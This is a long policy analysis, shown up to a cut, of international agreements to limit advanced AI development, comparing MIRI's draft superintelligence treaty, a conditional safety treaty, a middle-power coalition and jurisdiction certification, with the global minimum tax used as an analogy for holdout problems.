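Pillar Two, the other part of the 2021 agreement, sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals to discourage countries from attracting companies with very low taxes. States implemented it through national laws based on the OECD's model rules, so it had no participation threshold and no state could block the others by refusing to ratify.

Suppose a company based in Country A has a subsidiary in Country B that earns €100 million and pays 5% tax. It has paid €10 million less than the minimum. The accounting firm RSM gives the order in which countries may collect the difference:

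1. Country B may collect the €10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, Country A may collect the money from the parent company.
3. If neither does, other participating countries where the group operates may collect it. They divide the amount according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each has. If Country C has three-quarters of the total and Country D a quarter, C gets €7.5 million and D gets €2.5 million.

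(The real calculation leaves out a modest return on the subsidiary's own staff and property.)

Under the third rule, the backstop, the company pays 15% whether or not A and B take part, so B's low rate no longer attracts its business. If B refuses to raise the rate, other governments collect €10 million that B could have had. The company also gains little by moving its headquarters outside the system, as long as it keeps operating in countries inside it.

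The backstop reduces the reward for staying out, much as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. But a country that applies the backstop collects revenue instead of losing trade, so governments have less reason to hesitate to use it, unless the outsider can retaliate.

### The exemption for American companies

The United States accepted the minimum tax in principle in 2021, but Congress never passed a matching law, according to the law firm Fenwick. American law already taxed companies' foreign profits, but in a way that did not satisfy the OECD's rules. Other countries could therefore have applied the backstop even to profits that American companies earned at home, if tax credits had cut the tax rate on those profits below 15%. A temporary exception protected many of those profits until the end of 2025.

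In the spring of 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop or a digital services tax to American companies. In June the other members of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) agreed to exempt US-based corporate groups. Congress then dropped the retaliatory tax at the request of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 jurisdictions accepted the exemption, according to Danes's *Pillar Two* (2026). The accounting firm EY (2026) explains that, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, other countries cannot apply the parent-company rule or the backstop to US-based groups but can still charge domestic top-up taxes. The exemption does not cover 2024 or 2025, according to Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, and each participating state has to write it into its own rules.

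According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. This is partly true, since the United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at a basic rate of 12.6%, not far below the minimum. But it pools profits from different countries, so a company can offset low taxes in one against high taxes in another, which the OECD's rules were meant to prevent. The other governments did not accept this approach as sufficient until Congress threatened to retaliate, which suggests that the threat mattered more than the merits of American law.

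If Country A in the example is the United States, Country B can still collect the €10 million. But if B chooses not to, no other participating country can, and the company may keep whatever part of it is not owed in American tax. B can therefore once again use a low rate to attract American companies. By exempting the United States, a powerful holdout, the participating states also reduced their pressure on smaller holdouts.

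American companies still pay the 15% minimum in countries that have adopted domestic top-up taxes, and those countries have a financial reason to keep the taxes. Any other country with a suitable tax system may apply for the exemption, but the news aggregator Particle.news reported in early January, citing the OECD's own register, that only the United States had qualified (*OECD Details Side‑by‑Side Global Minimum Tax Framework for U.S. Multinationals*).

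States that limited AI training could try a similar backstop, such as refusing to sell chips to companies in countries without the limit or barring models trained above it from their markets. This could work against a small country that wanted to host forbidden training runs, especially if the United States and China both took part. It would be much weaker against either of those two, because other states depend on both for trade and on the United States for most advanced AI chips. An exemption would also do far more damage than the one in the tax agreement, under which American companies still pay a good deal of tax. A leading AI developer exempt from a training cap could build the system the cap was meant to prevent.

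## A draft agreement led by the United States and China to halt superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. No limit on AI could work without both countries. MIRI believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

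The draft has fifteen articles, notes on each, and appendices on how governments might reach such an agreement. The drafters offer it as an example to negotiate over and describe many of its numbers as guesses. MIRI's *Summary* restated the terms in plainer language in May 2026, and a conference version with the same abstract appeared that July.

### What the parties would give up

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments use the word "superintelligence" differently, and this approach could let them argue about the numerical limits instead of the definition.

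Article IV bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The draft's limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft lets people keep using them but forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

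Every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The owners could keep the chips and run existing models on them. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed below the chip limit could not easily break the training ban. At the same rate per chip, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and one of 1,000 in about twelve days.

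Article V gives states 120 days to find every such cluster and move it into declared sites. An appendix sets a slower timetable. States are expected to have clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, but they have two years for the rest. A state could follow the appendix exactly and still violate Article V, which would give a suspicious rival grounds for complaint.

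The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise allow more capable AI to be trained under the ceiling. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Parties would have to ban research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or makes it much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips, and they could not fund, teach or publish such research. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses could continue, and some could get permission for larger training runs.

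### Why a pause by one country would be short

The drafters estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These estimates rest on a 2025 comparison of leading models and measure how far behind the followers were at that time. They do not show how long a pause would delay superintelligence, since the drafters say it is unclear how far the leading models were from it. MIRI argues that a country in second place would reach the point where the leader had stopped and then continue. Catching up might take longer than six months if that country had been learning from the leader's new models, or less if it hired researchers who had lost their jobs because of the pause.

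The United States might refuse to stop until China was also bound because of the six-month figure. The longer estimate suggests that the two countries could start together without waiting for everyone else, then spend the next year or so bringing in other states. Requiring a fixed list of states to ratify first, as the test ban treaty does with 44, could easily use up more time than the two countries would risk losing by starting alone.

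### A council of two

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, resembles an ordinary UN treaty. The November draft has nearly the same limits but gives the United States and China much more control.

| | Version on the book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with others possible later |
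| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A new agency decides, and 30 days' silence normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Amendments | No party may object | Consensus of the council |

An agreement with a council of two is easier for the United States and China to accept than one with a council of 15, where other states could outvote them both on inspections of their own data centres. With only two members, neither has to accept a new limit that it opposes. The head of the coalition's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep it.

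The consensus rule also lets a country suspected of a violation block its own investigation. If American intelligence reported a secret training run at a Chinese military site, the United States could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Article X would require the council's consensus, so China could block the visit. China could also block a formal finding that it had violated the agreement. Negotiators could turn the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country into a right to that many, like the INF Treaty's yearly quotas.

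Both powers would also verify compliance through their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. The United States could therefore reach its own conclusion about the suspected site, but it would have no agreed way to prove its case. It could then only impose sanctions, use force or leave the agreement.

Members other than the United States and China would have much less influence. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and the draft does not limit either inspector's reasons for refusing. Either would be tempted to refuse in order to protect a company at home. The two powers could also amend the agreement without France's consent.

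### Leaving the agreement

A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the nuclear test ban treaty. During that year it must remove from its territory, or permanently disable, its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster above the limit. After it leaves, the other parties may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

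These terms would discourage a small country from joining to get chips and then leaving with them, but they are poorly suited to a dispute between the two leading powers. If China secretly broke the training ban and the United States decided to leave, Article XV would require the United States to give up its data-centre chips while China kept its own. General treaty law would offer another way out, because it allows the injured party to suspend or end a two-state treaty after a material breach. But the draft does not specify whether a state that did so would still have to surrender its chips. It also does not release one power from the limits when the other breaks them, so a government that wanted a reciprocal commitment would have to negotiate that clause.

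It would be hard to force the United States or China to hand over its chips. The drafters concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and they point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. They suggest stronger measures that governments could add. Each power could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or chips could stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. The switches would be dangerous in an unrelated crisis because one side could use them to cripple the other's economy, whereas chips disabled by a lapsed licence could be turned back on.

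### When the agreement would start

The draft describes the United States and China as essential, but none of its fifteen articles specifies which states, or how many, must ratify it before it takes effect. Several provisions depend on the date of entry into force. The 120-day period for registering chips and the three years before the first review conference both start on that date, which also determines which models count as existing ones. The version on the book's website also omits the conditions for entry into force.

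The drafters leave many details to negotiation and may not have meant anything by the omission. Its effect would depend on who negotiates the treaty. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty takes effect only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. If only the United States and China negotiated, neither would be bound until both were, which is the result the draft needs. If 30 governments took part, any of them could keep the agreement from taking effect, including those with hardly any AI chips.

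An explicit clause naming only the United States and China would remove that risk, but if the agreement took effect with just those two members, every other state would start as a non-party. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. The United States would have to refuse chips to Britain and Japan and presume against sending chipmaking equipment to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

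Taiwan could hardly join a treaty with China as a state, so the drafters propose that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material. That arrangement would have to be ready when the treaty took effect. It would be safer for the trade rules to take effect later, under a separate condition, as in the Kigali Amendment. The United States and China could then stop training immediately while other states had time to ratify.

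Verification raises a similar timing problem. The training ban would apply immediately, but each party would have up to 120 days to hand over its chip register. During that time, each power would have to observe the ban without a full declared count of its rival's chips. According to an appendix, governments are expected to have located all domestic clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, and to send inspectors to the largest sites on the first day. Negotiators could make these steps a condition of entry into force so that, as under the INF Treaty, each side had a baseline before it had to give anything up.

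The draft also does nothing to stop developers from rushing to finish large training runs between signature and entry into force. They could keep using the resulting models afterwards, as long as none was a superintelligence.

The draft also states no trigger for ending the halt. The drafters suggest that governments might want to see years of success in *alignment* (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), along with protection against misuse and a single development project under global monitoring, but these suggestions are not in the articles. Since the council decides by consensus, either power could keep the halt in place long after the other thought it unnecessary.

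### Six stages without triggers

Governments are unlikely to adopt the whole agreement at once, so Appendix C describes how they might work up to it. The drafters call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan.

| Stage | Main steps | How each side's conduct depends on the other's | What each side can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration; tracking of chips; early research on verification | Neither will be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Very little |
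| 2 | Secure communication channels; yearly confidential disclosures; advance notice of large training runs | Both disclose the same kinds of information | Only what its own intelligence can confirm |
| 3 | Negotiations on the limits; tests of chip monitoring | Both take part in the tests | Whether the methods work, before any limit applies |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | Both accept the same limits | Compliance, through the agreement's inspections |
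| 5 | Research on safe superintelligence and its effects on society | Both maintain the halt | Continued compliance |
| 6 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |

The promise on cyberattacks is the most clearly reciprocal step, because a promise not to strike first no longer binds a state once the other has struck. The disclosures in the second stage would probably become reciprocal in practice, because a government that sent its rival a list of data centres and got nothing back would be unlikely to send another the next year. The move from the third stage to the fourth is the only one that puts verification first, since the two governments test the monitoring before they accept the ban.

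None of the stages has a deadline or a stated event that starts the next one. The third stage does not specify what result would count as a successful test or who would judge it, so either government could keep testing for years and claim to be making progress. The vagueness is most dangerous in the last step, where the appendix does not specify who would decide that researchers had solved the problem of building superintelligence safely.

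The limits all take effect at once in the fourth stage. Equal steps like those in the nuclear treaties would work better for monitoring chips than for the training ceiling, because a single forbidden training run could produce a lasting advantage. The United States and China could start by monitoring their largest data centres. The draft's notes discuss a phased schedule of this kind and its drawback, which is that states would have more time to hide chips.

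The two governments' September 2026 plan for an AI incident channel resembles part of the second stage. They have not announced the rest of that stage, which consists of disclosures and advance notice of training runs.

### States that stay out

MIRI accepts that a single careless project outside the coalition could defeat the whole effort. It also expects less dramatic problems: researchers might move to countries without limits, firms there could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, and members might secretly move forbidden work abroad.

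The coalition would first respond by making membership attractive. Members could use its monitored computing clusters for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of compliance. Non-parties could not buy new AI chips, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-parties. The draft lacks the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties found to be observing its limits. An AI agreement might need such an exemption for governments that accepted inspections but would not join a treaty run by the United States and China.

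The United States and China cannot deny chips to non-parties on their own. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean and American firms make most of the specialised memory. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the necessary participants. Requiring both to join before the agreement takes effect would secure the supply chain from the start, but would give each a veto. Both depend heavily on trade with the United States and China, so recruiting them before the trade rules began would probably be enough.

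If persuasion and sanctions failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party could take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there was credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, state publicly what would make it stop, and take no territory. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

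A non-party would have made no such promise. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty between the United States and China could not remove a third state's right to object or to defend itself. The threat might not be credible against a non-party with nuclear weapons.

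### Objections and the drafters' replies

The drafters themselves raise most of the main objections, beginning with the lack of political will. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that less demanding early steps can begin before then. MIRI adds that political support for a policy can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss.

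The agreement depends heavily on whether leaders come to share the institute's view that nobody can win the race. In a talk a few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, said that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would give a state no advantage because it would kill its builders too (Scher, 2025). If both governments believed that, neither would have much reason to cheat. President Trump assumed that the race can be won when he remarked that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that thinks it can win will cheat unless verification is very good.

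Scher thought that large data centres are easy to find but small ones may not be, and he called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He imagined both governments setting aside some chips and a few leading scientists for a secret project before the inspectors arrived. The proposed remedies include interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and spying. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but tracking them would help much less once AI systems did most of the research. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously contribute enough to this research to make their use dangerous. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a halt today might have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

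Another objection is that the agreement would give governments dangerous powers over their own citizens, since it requires them to track researchers and supervise computing. The drafters admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would face a constitutional challenge, and Scher considers the law on comparable nuclear secrets unsettled.

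Foreign inspectors would also put military and commercial secrets at risk. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as automated monitoring in place of visits. Armed forces may not accept the agreement otherwise, but a rival would most expect to find a hidden project in a military data centre.

The drafters respond to concerns about escalation by arguing that states would attack a project they considered an existential threat whether or not a treaty mentioned the use of force. They think written rules would strengthen deterrence and make force harder to abuse. This argument is more convincing when applied to a small state acting alone than to the two leading powers. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on evidence that China disputed, only a council on which both countries had a veto could review the attack. A right to inspect the site before any attack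 would do more to prevent a war than rules on the use of force.

The agreement would also have drawbacks, which its drafters list as lost AI capabilities, costs to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They reply that people could keep using current models and specialised research would continue, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. According to surveys the drafters cite, many experts put the risk at around that level. But someone who thought it was one in ten thousand, or that advanced AI would soon prevent many deaths from disease, could reasonably reject the agreement.

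Some critics would prefer a shorter halt, or expect AI systems to solve the alignment problem themselves. The drafters think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They doubt that early AI systems could solve the problem quickly, or that anyone could be confident of controlling systems capable enough to solve it. They also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

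## Proposals that start with fewer states or wait for evidence of danger

MIRI's drafters would halt AI development without waiting for clearer signs of danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that states agree in advance on who looks for those signs and what must happen when they appear. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments would test the largest models and pause a model's development only if the testers found its risk unacceptable.

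Other researchers would start with fewer states and rely on trade to bring in the rest. Some propose a coalition of *middle powers*, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that matter to the AI industry but cannot match the United States or China. Others propose certifying countries whose AI rules meet a common standard.

### A pause that starts with a finding of danger

The idea goes back to *if-then commitments*, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each adopted in some form by 2024. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, these commitments require its developer to have certain safeguards in place, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to stop users from getting that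 help and thieves from stealing the model.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can accept the same promise, because the safeguards are required only once the dangerous capability arrives. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that offers states a similar bargain. Two of the three authors work for a Dutch non-profit that first proposed the treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*.

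A developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to let *AI safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced models, examine it at intervals during development. The institutes would see some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of human control, governments would have to make the developer pause. The proposal would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some other proposals, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

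They leave the compute threshold to the institutes. The other proposals they review set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the low end in about four minutes and the high end in 29 days. The threshold matters less here than in MIRI's draft because a model that crosses it would be tested rather than banned. The institutes could also lower it as algorithms improved, without every state having to ratify an amendment. But with a very low threshold, they would have far more models to test than they could examine closely.

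### When the testers disagree

The proposal has no rule for cases where institutes disagree about whether a model is too dangerous. Suppose five institutes test every model independently, and each has a 10% chance of judging a safe model too dangerous and a 30% chance of missing the danger in an unsafe one. The chances of pausing over a safe model and of failing to pause over an unsafe one depend heavily on how many institutes must agree before a pause begins.

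| Institutes that must find danger | Chance of pausing a safe model | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.2% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

Real institutes would share methods, and therefore some mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than the table implies. Their governments would also have their own interests. If any one institute could order a pause, a Chinese institute could stop an American company's best model. If all of them had to agree, each government could protect its companies by having its institute refuse.

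Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to test closely only the models that companies develop in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024. The United States would find it much harder to accept a Chinese institute's word that China's most advanced model was safe. China had no official institute when they wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

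The treaty is also unclear about inconclusive tests. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But governments must act only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Inconclusive results would be common, because a model that seems harmless in testing may show a dangerous ability when prompted differently or given more tools. The Carnegie primer suggests leaving a margin, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. The treaty could adopt the same margin for pauses.

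### Danger triggers and participation triggers

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a *danger trigger*, which depends on what AI systems can do, while the test ban's requirement of 44 ratifications is a *participation trigger*, which depends on who has joined. A depositary can count ratifications, but experts have to judge whether a model is dangerous, perhaps against the wishes of their own government.

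A participation trigger protects a state from accepting a limit while its rival remains free of it, while a danger trigger protects it from giving up useful AI before there is a strong reason to. Scholefield and colleagues write that the United States and China would both have to be parties for their treaty to be effective, but they recommend no condition for entry into force, so the holdout problem remains. The danger trigger might make that problem easier to solve, since a government that doubts the danger would expect never to have to pause. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement was less hopeful, and compared the leading AI states to large polluters that resist cutting their emissions.

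Negotiators could require both a finding of danger and China's participation before any pause, but then the finding would have no effect while China stayed out. If the finding alone triggered a pause, the United States might have to stop by itself just as one of its companies was about to finish its most valuable model.

### A coalition of middle powers

In 2025 researchers linked to the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI published a plan that does not assume the United States or China will cooperate at first. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence or persuade those two countries to stop. A middle power that allies with one of them must hope that its ally builds superintelligence safely and then respects its independence. Under the plan, middle powers would instead act together to prevent anyone from building it.

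The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India could meet both conditions by themselves. The EU has about 18% of output and 5.5% of the population, and India has about 3.5% and 18%. Rich countries could not meet the population condition alone, because the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 9% of the world's people. Without India, they would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan.

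Neither the United States nor China could block the agreement by staying out. But the threshold is based on a coalition's size, not its control over chips, so members could reach it without Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose companies the United States and China would find hardest to replace.

The coalition would press other states to accept limits and inspections like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence before any attack. The plan thus relies on states' participation to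 start the agreement and on evidence of danger to raise the penalties.

Members would impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation among them. Their pressure would grow as more states joined, as it did under the ozone treaty. The researchers hope that the coalition would eventually be so large that either leading power could badly weaken the other by joining, and that both might then prefer to join.

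In a variant for European states, a coalition open to any country would announce deliberately ambiguous thresholds for action. The ambiguity would let members back down without embarrassment but make it harder to act together, since any reluctant member could claim that nobody had crossed a threshold.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) asks less of the founding states. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI laws and enforcement met minimum standards. National regulators would still supervise the companies, so a state with leading laboratories would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. International bodies for aviation and shipping already work in a similar way.

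Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods that contain AI or depend on it in their supply chain. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries. Suppose companies in Country C export €100 billion of such goods a year. They sell €40 billion to certified countries, €35 billion to Country D (a large uncertified country), and €25 billion elsewhere.

C loses the €40 billion if it stays uncertified but can keep all €100 billion if it gets a certificate, because certified countries may not buy these goods from uncertified ones but may still sell finished goods to them. But once certified, C must stop buying D's goods, so D loses C's market as well as the founders' and has more reason to seek a certificate itself.

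D could also retaliate by closing its market to C. C would then lose €35 billion by joining, compared with €40 billion by staying out, and the cost of the new regulation could easily cancel the €5 billion advantage of joining. Certification would therefore spread most easily if the founders were more important customers than the countries outside.

States often leave the burdensome work of enforcing international rules to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification after some lead time, so a country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would risk losing access to certified markets. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. They might do so for a powerful offender, as they did when they exempted American companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

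*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a few major states would be enough to start the system. The longer report recommends agreeing on the system's structure within six months of a summit. A small group could also serve as a fallback if wider talks failed.

The import ban would be hard to apply because customs officers could hardly tell whether a manufacturer had used AI to design a car. The ozone treaty's parties dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs for a similar reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids this problem by focusing on chips. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced chips to states outside it. Members would accept international safeguards and track their own chips. The agreement would need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan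 and South Korea.

The certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions dealt with the same subjects but differed on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea do so by combining a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold.

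Trager and colleagues' most serious omission is AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought that limits on military AI would take longer to negotiate. A certified state could therefore regulate its companies strictly while training a more powerful model in a military laboratory.

### If the United States joins and China does not

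Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the United States would at first pay for little more than tests and audits. But if the institutes found an American model too dangerous, its developer would have to stop while Chinese companies continued. Knowing this, the American institute might hesitate to find a model too dangerous.

The middle-power coalition would gain about a quarter of the world's output and most of the leading chip designers. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also belonged, it could cut China off from nearly all advanced chips made abroad. MIRI thinks China is making slow progress in replacing these chips with its own. China could still train models on the chips it already had and on those it made later, so an embargo would delay its work more than stop it. Isolating China completely would be very expensive for members that depend on its factories.

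Certification would probably spread fastest in this case. Most countries want American chips and access to American customers, so they would have a good reason to adopt the standard. Chinese companies would lose sales in certified countries but could still develop AI for their large home market and the Chinese armed forces.

An article in the online magazine Persuasion recommends that the United States go first by banning superintelligence at home, as Sanders and Casar's bill would, and seek an international agreement to prevent it elsewhere.

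### If China joins and the United States does not

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would then bind the country that is behind in AI. A dangerous capability would probably appear first in an American model, which the treaty's institutes would have no right to test. If they found danger in a Chinese model, Chinese developers would have to stop while American ones could continue.

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join China in an embargo on the United States, because they rely on it for their defence, largely against China and North Korea. The middle-power coalition is therefore unlikely to cut American companies off from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, though doing so could cause great damage. The United States could also interrupt production of ASML's chipmaking machines, because their light sources come from an ASML subsidiary in California. Even under an embargo, it would keep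 the world's largest stock of AI chips.

Certified countries would have to give up American AI services, and many would hesitate to rely on Chinese ones instead. The US government could also threaten tariffs, as it has over digital taxes. Some countries would probably decline certification to keep access to the American market.

### Leverage, retaliation and time

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence the leading powers, but considers the plan infeasible because members would have no way to back down and would gain a great deal by defecting. For example, if all the main makers of AI memory outside the United States stopped selling to American companies, the first to resume sales could charge a very high price.

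The United States could encourage defection by offering exemptions to members one at a time. One of the plan's authors has conceded that the first version did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These might hold an existing coalition together, but they would also make governments more cautious about joining. The author also replied that the plan requires leaders who are convinced that superintelligence would either kill everyone or leave their country at another's mercy. Such a leader would be much harder to persuade to leave with an exemption.

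The United States can also withhold AI itself. In 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The US government could use the same power against countries that joined an embargo, although the episode suggests that this might also harm Americans.

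Leicht also doubts that access to a large market can still change how American companies develop AI. Leicht thinks rules that rely on market access work best when officials can settle them quietly, before politicians take much interest. AI is now too prominent for that, and companies can ask the US government to defend them. This is a serious objection to a certification system led by Europe, but it would be much weaker if the United States were one of the founders.

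Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be economically suicidal. Leicht would rather middle powers protected themselves against the misuse of AI and the loss of jobs and income to American companies. Forethought, a research group, goes further and recommends that they help the United States and use its need for allies against China as a bargaining chip. That might secure them a share of the benefits, but it would speed up the race that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is meant to stop. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from the NUS Asia Research Institute, takes a position between these, arguing that the middle powers must now build the international safety frameworks themselves, but in close cooperation with Silicon Valley.

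All these proposals need time. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which asks for much less than an embargo, received only one ratification in its first two years. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The plan includes a right to use force partly for this reason. But few middle powers could credibly threaten to attack data centres in a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

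The Persuasion article warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could, within a few years, let developers build superintelligence with so few resources that monitoring would be impossible. A treaty that pauses development only after a finding of danger would therefore need monitoring in place while dangerous training runs are still large enough to detect.

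## Verifying chips, computation and models

Two rivals can start observing a joint limit only if each can tell that the other has started too. Each government would need to know how many AI chips its rival has and where they are, whether the rival has declared all its large sites, what the chips are doing, and which models they train or run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a violator will try to get past the check least likely to catch it, so the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check.

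Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each, in principle, help to answer all of these questions. Three are technical methods, which use security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judged that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers had developed and tested them much further. They considered a fairly easy case, in which thousands of chips run for several months. By contrast, MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require monitoring any cluster with more capacity than 16 chips.

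### How small a site matters

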